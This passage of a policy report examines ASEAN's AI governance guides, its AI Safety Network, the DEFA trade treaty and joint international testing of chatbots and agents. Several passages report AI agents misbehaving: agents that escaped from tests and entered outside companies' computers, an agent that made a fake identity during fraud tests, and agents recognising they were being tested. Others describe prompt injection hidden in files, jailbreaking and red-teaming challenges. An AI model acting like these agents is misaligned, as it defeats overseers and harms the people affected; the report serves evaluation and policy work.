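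Imagine an agent that pays invoices and updates customer records. It takes 2,000 actions a month, and each has a one in a thousand chance of causing minor harm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

An assessor who rates each action separately would place the agent in the low-severity, low-probability cell, which allows it to run by itself, but the agent will very probably cause some harm over a month.

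Severity has the same problem. Reading a customer list, copying it into a file and emailing a file are each routine, but together they can leak every customer's personal details. The matrix also produces one human role for the whole system, but an agent may need several. For example, Dayos, the automation company in Singapore's case studies, lets its agent reset passwords without an engineer but bars it from changing permissions.

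A human over the loop is useful only if the agent obeys when that person intervenes. The matrix assumes it will, and has no scale for what the agent can access or whether it can bypass a control.

The Guide addresses traditional AI, so these are gaps in its scope more than mistakes. One of its design questions is which actions an "AI agent" will perform autonomously, and a careful company could start there. For the rest, the company would do better to use Singapore's newer framework for agents.

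### The 2025 expansion on generative AI

The expansion is about six risks that ASEAN had already named in 2024:

- convincing mistakes, and output that seems human
- false information and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential data
- bias carried over from training data

ASEAN's recommendations include few instructions for companies. ASEAN addresses them to regional policymakers, not national governments, and the nine policy areas list things for ASEAN "to explore".

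| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Pool data in regional languages; coordinate rules on personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines; agree on what developers disclose to deployers |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what an incident is and how to report one |
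| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Encourage searches for vulnerabilities; share information on attacks |
| Content provenance | Share methods for identifying AI-generated content |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and AI safety institutes together |
| AI for public good | Collect good examples; educate the public |

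Regional agreement could be useful for incident reporting. Vietnam has since set its own definition of a serious incident and its own reporting deadlines, while Malaysia is considering a reporting duty that includes near misses. A company whose chatbot fails in both countries may eventually have to report the same failure in two different ways.

The 2024 definitions and practices continue to apply unless the expansion changes them. The expansion doesn't revise the matrix, so the same matrix, with the same gaps, applies to generative AI.

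### Loss of control as a future risk

ASEAN devotes a single page to frontier risks, the risks of highly advanced models. It describes concerns about dangerous use, such as help with biological weapons, controllability, and misalignment, in which self-improving agents pursue goals that harm people. It reports that experts disagree on whether AI could ever become fully independent of human constraint, but broadly agree that current technology cannot. ASEAN therefore places these risks under "future consideration" in the section's title.

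That judgement quickly became outdated. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 were far from fully independent, but they acted outside the limits people had set, and companies that run agents now have to plan for that.

ASEAN's only recommendation on safety and alignment research is to share it. Forums could help researchers agree on regional priorities, and talks between the members' AI safety institutes could prevent duplicate work. ASEAN does not propose joint funding or a research programme. The regional AI safety network that leaders approved in October 2025 may host these exchanges.

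The case studies may explain why frontier risks got so little space. Two of the four are language models for the region. One of these, PhoGPT, from the Vietnamese company VinAI, has 3.7 billion parameters and was trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took a few times 10²¹ FLOPs, less than a ten-thousandth of South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI. For the makers of such models, poor data in local languages is a more immediate problem than resistance to shutdown. But a hospital in Hanoi or Manila can also buy access to the most capable foreign models, which exposes it to their risks.

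### The Responsible AI Roadmap

ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 (ASEAN, 2025) gives governments more practical help. It drew on research by the consultancy Access Partnership, with funding from the American aid agency USAID. Superamanian (2026), the ASEAN Secretariat's head of digital economy, says in the presentation *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* that digital ministers endorsed the roadmap in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert gives the adoption date as 5 March in *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*.

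Some of the Roadmap's actions are for ASEAN as a whole. Others depend on how ready a country is.

| Readiness | Examples of what the government should do |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy, name a lead agency, build ways to monitor and reduce risks |
| Promising | Give the lead agency power to coordinate, promote risk tools, set up a regulatory sandbox |
| Advanced | Update governance frameworks for new AI issues, write rules to protect at-risk groups |

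This order makes sense for human control, because a country without a lead agency has no one to check whether a hospital can switch off its triage tool. The eight regional priorities, which include public-sector skills, start-ups, infrastructure and data sharing, have less to do with control. None directly concerns people's ability to stop a running system.

### The missing guidance on agents

Superamanian's March 2026 overview lists the 2024 Guide, the generative AI expansion and the Roadmap, but no later revision and no guidance on agents. In January 2026, ASEAN digital ministers met in Hanoi and adopted a declaration calling for more consistent AI policies and joint safety efforts. *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), an account of the meeting by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions agents only as a subject on which companies could help raise awareness.

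Singapore may fill the gap when it chairs ASEAN, as it plans to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). Singapore's IMDA already chairs the working group and has its own framework for AI agents, so a regional version would be an obvious project.

### Why ASEAN prefers voluntary rules

Members differ widely in money, institutions, technical skills and political priorities. According to ASEAN, experts in the region told the Roadmap's researchers that top-down approaches seldom work there for this reason. Vietnam's experience supports this view. It is one of the more ambitious members, yet three months after its AI law took effect, the portal for notifying the ministry had not opened. A government with fewer officials would struggle to supervise conformity assessments, even if a regional treaty required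 it to.

ASEAN also works by consensus, so a binding text would need every government's consent, and the most reluctant one could block or dilute it. With a voluntary guide, a country can adopt the parts it is ready for. ASEAN-BAC's *Advancing Responsible AI ASEAN’s Collective Approach*, from the bloc's business advisory council, goes further and places ASEAN's strength in shared values and action rather than harmonised policy. Businesses stand to benefit from that conclusion, but the practical argument about capacity doesn't depend on their support.

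### Business influence and uneven rules

Just after the Guide's 2024 launch, The Asia Group's *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* called it "relatively business-friendly". The consultancy meant this as a description, but critics can cite the documents to make the same point as a complaint. Each company rates its own risks, and no outside body checks the result. When a company decides whether customers may opt out of AI, it can treat the inefficiency of running a second system as a reason not to let them.

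Companies also helped shape the advice. For the 2025 expansion, ASEAN consulted specialists from the consulting firm Accenture, took its opening estimate of the economic opportunity from an Accenture report, and presented Accenture's internal programme as a case study. The reading list includes papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft. IMDA lists Google and Microsoft as partners of the working group. Its examples from academia and civil society are UNESCO and the ASEAN Foundation, neither of which specifically represents rejected loan applicants or patients.

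Industry's involvement helps because companies know which safeguards work and will ignore advice they cannot follow, but it is a problem when nobody with opposing interests has similar access. The Guide's wording on human review is good for applicants, but a bank can disregard it without consequences.

The other criticism, that voluntary guides cannot align national rules, is harder to answer. The US-ASEAN Business Council predicted in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) that the Guide's effect would depend on how closely governments drew on it. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) still described adoption and enforcement as dependent on each member's discretion and capacity.

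A bank that uses the same loan screener across the region can follow the Guide fully and still face different duties in each country, such as meeting conformity assessment requirements in Vietnam and respecting applicants' right to object in Indonesia. The Guide gives the bank's managers a common vocabulary for discussing these duties, but they still need legal advice in each country.

### How far members use the guides

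ASEAN itself acted on the 2024 recommendations within a year, setting up the working group and publishing the generative AI expansion. The expansion again recommends a collection of case studies, this time on generative AI.

There is less evidence of the guides' influence on national governments. Brunei has published a second edition of its *Guide on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, which now covers the risks of generative AI, according to The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026). Its title and new subject resemble those of ASEAN's guides, which suggests some influence but doesn't show which advice Brunei adopted. Vietnam drew mainly on models outside ASEAN, and it defines the high-risk level with an official list instead of asking each company to weigh severity and probability.

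There is even less evidence about companies. The two guides contain ten case studies in total. The organisations featured in the 2024 Guide had adopted their measures before it was published, so their examples show that the advice is workable but not that the Guide changed anyone's behaviour. A count of companies that have completed the Guide's risk questionnaire would be more useful, but neither the 2025 expansion nor Superamanian's overview gives one.

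## ASEAN's AI Safety Network and digital economy agreement

ASEAN's guides are voluntary for both governments and companies. Its members have also tried to bring their rules closer together through the ASEAN AI Safety Network and the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). The network is a forum for cooperation on AI safety and has no power to regulate. DEFA is a binding treaty, but it is mainly about trade, and its AI provisions appear to be soft.

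### The Safety Network's role

ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration on the network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. They wanted to benefit from AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring disciplines together and help governments develop national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It supports two existing bodies, the meeting of senior digital officials and the working group on AI governance that Singapore's IMDA chairs.

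Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding. The network therefore can't order a company to test a model or require a government to hand over incident records. Suppose an AI agent run by a company in Manila breaks into a hospital's computers in Bangkok. The network could put Philippine and Thai experts in touch and share what they learn with other members. Philippine and Thai authorities would be responsible for the investigation and any order to stop the agent, under their own laws.

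Malaysia proposed the network. Its digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi, and Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026)). The plan also included a governing council of senior ASEAN officials to set the network's direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

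It is less clear who will pay. The leaders left ministers to work out a sustainable funding model, and Gobind's January statement did not mention money. No budget or list of contributors appears to be public. As host, Malaysia may cover much of the cost, which would make the network depend on one government's budget.

### A slow start

The network has fallen behind schedule. In August 2025 ASEAN planned a first rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). In December the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the headquarters to open in early 2026. But in July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told a conference in Shanghai that the network would be "formally established within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

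There is no sign that the network has launched since then or published any research, test results or safety guidance, though officials may have done preparatory work out of public view. More than a year after the declaration, the network's documented progress consists mainly of two endorsements and the choice of a city.

In Shanghai, Kao called ASEAN's network the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. He also described a consensus that AI must not surpass or replace humans. That consensus does not specify how closely people should watch an AI system, and the network has not yet helped members agree on this.

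A working network would help the smaller members most. Singapore can test agents with Google, but a country with a handful of AI specialists cannot, and it could learn a great deal from others' results. MyDIGITAL says the network is meant for members at every stage of development. The plan's weakness is that it depends on richer members' willingness to share staff and findings, because the countries that would gain the most have the least to contribute.

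### The treaty and its AI provisions

Ministers from all eleven ASEAN members signed DEFA in Metro Manila on 14 November 2026. It replaces a 2019 e-commerce agreement and is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). Besides AI, it covers online trade, data and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, cybersecurity, competition and the movement of skilled workers, as ASEAN (2026) announced when the negotiations ended.

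The day after the signing, the text was still not public, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), although Singapore's trade ministry had expected to release it at the signing. Without the text, nobody outside government can say for certain whether the AI article obliges members to do anything. The available descriptions suggest that it mostly encourages them to cooperate:

- In 2023 ministers placed AI under the heading "Cooperation on Emerging Topics". The aim was to set up ways for regulators to work together so that standards and regulations keep up with technology (ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023)).
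- JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, wrote before the text was final that most members had no AI regulation of their own. It therefore expected the cooperation to build skills and capacity instead of setting enforceable standards, and advised Japanese technology companies to treat the provisions as political commitments.
- In July 2026, after the negotiations had ended, Kao still described this part of the treaty as cooperation.

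Cepeda probably overstates DEFA's provisions on AI in reporting that the treaty sets "common rules" in several areas, including AI, though the description may well fit payments. Two news agencies summarised the speech Philippine trade secretary Cristina Roque gave at the signing. They disagreed about which areas the treaty covers, as 蕃新聞 points out, and neither summary included AI. Negotiators could have strengthened the AI article in the final weeks, but nobody has suggested that they did.

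### How a binding treaty can contain a soft clause

"Legally binding" describes the treaty as a whole. A government that joins has to do what each article requires, but an article can require very little. These invented clauses show the range:

| Wording | What a government has to do | How another government could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall accept electronic invoices from other members" | Accept them | Produce one rejected invoice |
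| "Shall cooperate on AI governance" | Take some part in joint work | Show that it refused to take part at all |
| "Shall endeavour to adopt AI safety standards" | Make a genuine attempt | Show that it never tried |
| "May share the results of AI tests" | Nothing | Impossible |

All four clauses could appear in the same binding treaty. A government with no AI safety standards could comply with the third for years, as long as it could show that a committee was working on them. National laws contain similar wording. South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, but it only requires companies to "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights.

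Negotiators have good reasons for writing soft clauses. A country without an AI law can't honestly promise to enforce one, and a strict article might have kept some members from signing. A soft clause also gives officials a mandate to meet regularly, and they can agree on something firmer later. But ministers might cite the treaty as proof that the region has binding AI rules, when it only binds members to hold talks.

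### Disputes and ratification

According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, ASEAN instruments with "treaty" or "agreement" in the title usually create obligations that members can enforce through dispute settlement. DEFA may differ, since trade negotiators sometimes exclude chapters on cooperation from dispute settlement. Even without such an exclusion, a government would struggle to win a case about a duty to cooperate. Such disputes are normally between governments, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system would still have to rely on national law.

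Singapore's trade ministry says that DEFA will enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing. Members also have to approve it at home. Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a Philippine trade official, told reporters in March 2026 that the text would go through each country's own process and that the Philippines would have to ratify it (BusinessWorld). It is unclear how the fixed date fits with eleven separate approvals. The treaty might take effect in May for the members that are ready and later for the others, or the date might slip.

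Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, described a similar arrangement for projects under the treaty, in which countries that are ready can go ahead and others can join later. The projects he mentioned as possible priorities were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, none of which concerns AI safety.

### Source code, data flows and cybersecurity

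Other parts of DEFA could affect AI oversight more than the AI article does, especially the provision on source code. Trade agreements often forbid governments to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. This protects the company from copying, but it can also hinder inspectors. In *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (2025), Mahusin and Priliadi of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) list conformity assessments and oversight of algorithms among the activities that could be affected.

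Members started from different positions. Indonesia has requirements for public procurement, Malaysia allows access in criminal investigations, and Thailand relies on trade secret law. Mahusin and Priliadi recommended keeping a basic ban on forced disclosure while clearly protecting legitimate government access. They also wanted negotiators to clarify how the rule treats algorithms.

An inspector can check whether a bank's staff are able to stop its AI loan screener, for example, by having them try, without reading any code. Finding out why the screener rejects so many applicants from one district is harder and may require access to the model itself. Much of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and it is debatable whether these count as source code. If the ban on demanding source code covers only code in the narrow sense, an inspector could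 still demand the weights. If it extends to algorithms in general, a foreign supplier could try to withhold both the code and the weights.

JETRO reports that governments can invoke national security to get around the ban, and that other members can't dispute this. Such an exception would help a government examine an agent that threatens the power grid, but it would do little for rejected loan applicants, because few people would call unfair lending a threat to national security. Consumers Association of Penang's *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a coalition of civil society groups feared DEFA could limit governments' power to audit code and algorithms for bias and discrimination. An exception for ordinary regulatory inspections would address most of that concern.

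The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific trade pact, also has provisions on source code and data flows, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to both the CPTPP and DEFA, so their regulators will have to check two sets of exceptions before they demand a foreign company's code.

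The rules on data flows affect where evidence about an AI accident is stored. If a company in Singapore runs an agent for a hospital in Jakarta, the agent's logs may be on a server in Singapore. Freer data transfers make it easier for the company to monitor all its agents from one place, but they don't in themselves give an Indonesian inspector access to the logs after an accident. Gan said countries could open up data flows in particular sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Vietnam would probably rely on the security safeguard to defend its requirement that certain AI applications run on national infrastructure.

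DEFA provides for cooperation on cybersecurity, and Roque mentioned online threats and scams. Such cooperation could be useful after an incident like those of 2026, when AI agents under test entered outside companies' computers. Officials would first need to trace where the intrusion came from, which is much quicker if those in both countries already know whom to call.

### A common baseline for banks

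On 13 and 14 November 2026, while DEFA was being finalised elsewhere in Metro Manila, the region's banking associations met in Makati. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that they agreed to continue work on an ASEAN-wide baseline for AI governance in banking, because differences between national rules can stop a bank from using the same AI system in several countries.

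The baseline does not exist yet. The next step is a roadmap that sets priorities and assigns responsibilities. The associations want practical, principles-based guidance that each market can adopt at its own pace. They also agreed to share more information on AI-driven cyberattacks and to hold workshops on scams and fraud twice a year instead of once.

A single industry is more likely to agree on details than eleven governments writing rules for every use of AI. Banks across the region sell similar products, already answer to financial regulators and worry about the same failures. They could agree, for instance, that a credit officer must independently approve every large loan that an AI system recommends. The lending entry on Vietnam's high-risk list would not cover a system used this way, and in countries without an AI law the bank would be doing more than the law requires.

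But the associations can't change national law. They also represent banks rather than borrowers, so they have more interest in a baseline that makes AI easier to deploy across borders than in one that gives rejected applicants a right to human review. The baseline would have more influence if central banks used it when they inspect lenders.

### Do these bodies bring the rules closer together?

The case for regional agreements is reasonable. Ranosa-Joshi (2026) notes in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* that harmonised rules could lower compliance costs and help smaller businesses join regional supply chains. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* describes DEFA as an opportunity to align the region's AI governance with global standards.

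DEFA also shows that ASEAN's consensus method can produce a binding treaty. Members signed it three years and two months after negotiations began. CSIS Indonesia (2026), a think tank in Jakarta, credits the agreement to intensive negotiation and consensus-building under four successive chairs (Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and the Philippines). Officials were still negotiating several articles in March 2026, and in May ministers had to direct them to settle the rest.

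That pace is tolerable for rules on electronic invoices, which change slowly, but it is a serious problem for AI. When the negotiations began in September 2023, ASEAN had not yet published its first guide on AI. By the time ministers signed, companies were giving AI agents access to payments and customer records, and Singapore had revised its framework for agents once.

Governments also had a stronger incentive to agree on trade. ASEAN expects the treaty to help the region's digital economy reach US$2 trillion by 2030, about double the US$1 trillion expected on current trends. Even if that forecast is too optimistic, it gave every member a reason to sign. Nobody can offer a comparable estimate of the gains from a shared rule on shutting down AI agents, and a country that adopts such a rule first may worry about losing investment to a neighbour that doesn't.

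Differences in capacity are the other obstacle. ERIA counted only six members with explicit AI strategies. Letting the ready countries go first, as Gan described, prevents the slowest member from holding up everyone else. It can also divide ASEAN into countries with working safeguards and countries without them, and companies could avoid the safeguards by operating in the second group.

Openness would help as well. The leaders' declaration on the Safety Network names civil society as a partner. The groups that wrote about DEFA in October 2025 complained that they had seen no drafts and had no meaningful say (Consumers Association of Penang), and labour groups repeated the criticism after the signing, according to Daily Tribune's *DEFA*. Negotiators often keep trade texts confidential so that they can make concessions without a public fight at home, but that reason is much weaker once the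 ministers have signed.

Neither DEFA nor the network has yet led to a documented change in a national AI rule. Vietnam wrote its law and Malaysia drew up its proposals before DEFA was in force or the network had opened. That may not change much in the next year. Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027, and *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that its priorities are wider AI adoption and easier use of data across borders.

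A common form for incident reports would be a small but useful start. The Safety Network could draft it without any regulatory power, and Vietnam and Malaysia could accept it and still keep their own regulatory powers.

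## Joint testing, shared standards and outside partners

Countries can also bring their expectations closer together without a treaty or common law by testing AI systems in the same way. The main group doing this, founded in November 2024, is a network of government AI institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and Singapore is the only member from ASEAN.

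The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot on one model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this pilot a proof of concept. Japan and South Korea took part in the next two, which provide much more evidence on whether safeguards work in Asian languages.

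### How the institutes tested chatbots and agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the multilingual test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A separate AI model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people fluent in the language then checked its marks. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

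The third exercise covered agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain. In Singapore's part, each agent had simulated tools and faced three kinds of task:

- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport
- a harmless request in which a file or web page hides an attacker's instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else
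- a harmless request with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password

An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction, or avoided the trap or asked the user what to do.

| | Multilingual test | Agent test (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
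| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models, the larger one closed and the smaller one open |
| Full test set | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of acceptable or passing results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| How often people disagreed with the AI judge | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia in the multilingual test, and the agent test included no such language. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian or Filipino.

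### Do safeguards hold outside English?

In the multilingual test, both models did modestly worse overall in other languages than in English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as did languages with less training data, such as Kiswahili. Jailbreaking was a serious weakness that is not visible in the averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave an acceptable answer to jailbreak attempts only about half the time. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

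For agents, the choice of language mattered less than the choice of model. English did better for the larger model but not for the smaller one, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. Small differences could easily be chance. If an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks in one language, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

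The agents' low pass rates are the more worrying result, but not every failure was harmful. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use its tools properly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent would make fewer of these errors, but it would also be better at completing a fraud.

South Korea's institute tested whether safety depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. It varied temperature from 0 to 1 in eleven steps and found no significant difference. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tasks that the testers could not fully explain.

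### What the AI judges missed

Testing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so companies increasingly use another model to mark them. The multilingual test shows the danger of relying on this. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The marking model accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help someone test the man's DNA without his consent. This was the most common kind of disagreement between the marking model and human reviewers.

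Such errors can matter for a legal threshold. China's 2024 document for chatbot filings required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. In the joint test, the judge and human reviewers disagreed on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. If a provider used a similar judge, the judge's mistakes alone could decide whether its chatbot passed.

A single run could also miss a dangerous ability, and the results on fraud and leaks come from only one run in each language. In the cybersecurity part of the agent test, the British, European and Australian institutes gave two other models ten attempts at each hacking puzzle. On one set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others.

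Neither exercise tested whether a person could stop an agent in the middle of a task. In the fraud tests, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while noting that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. In English, testers found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. China's TC260 warns that a model may behave differently once it recognises a test, and these cases suggest that agents can recognise even a simple one.

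### Who runs the tests, and who writes the guide

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the roles of all ten members and found that several others mainly contributed tasks, translations or analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but there is no record of its institute running a model in any exercise. Canada, a much richer country, was in a similar position. The records don't show whether either country chose this role.

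If an ASEAN member such as Thailand or Indonesia joined a future test only to translate prompts and check answers, the test would cover its languages, but its officials still couldn't repeat it when a new model came out. Local checking matters because the judges of the agent test disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. To avoid this dependence, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

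Agreement on testing methods has moved further than agreement on who does the testing. In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends that independent evaluators decide what they are measuring before testing, apply the same scoring criteria to every model, and check automated scores against human scores on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards by mock attackers, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it probably excludes tests for resistance to shutdown. The members intend to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

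The guide builds on a draft by the US standards agency, NIST. This gives the US government influence over testing methods in Japan, South Korea and Singapore without a trade deal or treaty. NIST (2026) openly states that the American AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A good method is worth adopting whoever drafted it, but the other members should check that it suits their own languages and laws.

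### The red-teaming challenge in Singapore

IMDA has run two regional challenges in which participants try to make AI systems fail. The first, in late 2024, tested four models for cultural bias: Claude, Aya, Llama and Singapore's SEA-LION. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts from nine countries took part, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and over 300 more people joined online. Participants wrote their own prompts in English and regional languages.

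A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the cases of bias they found, Campaign Asia reported. That is a share of successful attempts, not of all conversations, but it shows that ordinary users can run into bias without trying hard. Stereotypes also varied by country. Race was more prominent in Singapore, while religion or geography could matter more elsewhere, so a test translated from English may check for the wrong prejudice.

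The first challenge tested models, and the second tested whether finished applications, such as customer service chatbots, leak data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, with observers from ASEAN's working group and the network of institutes (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. IMDA's proposed remedies include strengthening safeguards for each language and designing applications so that no action is trusted by default.

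This seems to contradict the agent test, which found no consistent effect of language. The difference may come from the method. The agent test used fixed tasks that the institutes had translated, while participants in the challenge could change their approach when an attack failed and use slang or flattery that works in their own language. Real attackers do the same, so a bank that serves customers in Thai would learn more from a Thai-speaking attacker than from a translated list of prompts. Fixed tasks are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions.

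### What a crosswalk proves

A crosswalk matches each requirement of one framework to its nearest counterpart in another, which helps a company that has tested its system in Singapore use the same evidence elsewhere. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore has also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

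Take a bank with an AI loan screener. A simplified row on human oversight, written here as an illustration, would look like this:

| AI Verify | NIST framework | Evidence the bank could use for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight: the company answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents | Map 3.5: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Its oversight policy, the names and training of its reviewers, and records of internal reviews |

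Because of the match, the bank needs only one policy on the subject. The match doesn't show that the policy is good, that the reviewers follow it, or that the two frameworks are equally strict.

The bank could also choose the wrong row. Manage 2.4, another item in the NIST framework, calls for mechanisms to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways its owner did not intend. A policy on who reviews loan decisions satisfies Map 3.5 but not Manage 2.4, for which the bank needs a working stop function and someone with the authority to use it.

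ISO/IEC 42001 differs from both frameworks because an accredited body can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers the organisation's management, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems, but doesn't certify that each model it uses is safe. A certified bank's loan screener can still be faulty, though the bank may be more likely to notice the fault.

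A crosswalk also has no legal force of its own. An American customer may accept an AI Verify report as evidence, but a Vietnamese inspector still has to apply Vietnam's conformity assessment. Crosswalks would do more for alignment if regulators stated which evidence they accept for each requirement.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In October 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary scheme that Japan launched for developers of advanced AI. The code has eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting incidents, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Its list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models, which are closely related to loss of control. South Korea, Singapore and Thailand support the process through a wider group of countries.

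The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, launched a questionnaire about the code in February 2025 and published the first companies' answers that April. The questions include how a company identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents. Readers can compare developers' policies more easily than when each company chose its own format.

The OECD doesn't audit companies' answers, and a company can report that it tests for dangerous abilities without revealing that the last test went badly. The answers cover many of the same subjects as South Korea's duties for high-performance AI, so a developer could probably use the same risk assessment for both. Companies choose whether to answer the OECD, but South Korea's ministry can demand a report from any company those duties cover.

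### What Japan and Australia offer ASEAN

Two partners announced cooperation on AI safety at the ASEAN summits in Manila in November 2026. On 16 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented a digital package that would reduce regulatory and technical barriers, develop AI safety standards and train workers. He told ASEAN leaders that "humans must remain in control of AI", but gave few details of how Australia would fund or carry out the package, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

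Australia is offering standards that it hasn't yet adopted. Its government plans to introduce an AI safety bill in parliament in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls at every stage of development. If the bill passes, ASEAN members could study a working example of mandatory outside testing. Australia would also gain, because its companies could sell more easily in countries with similar rules.

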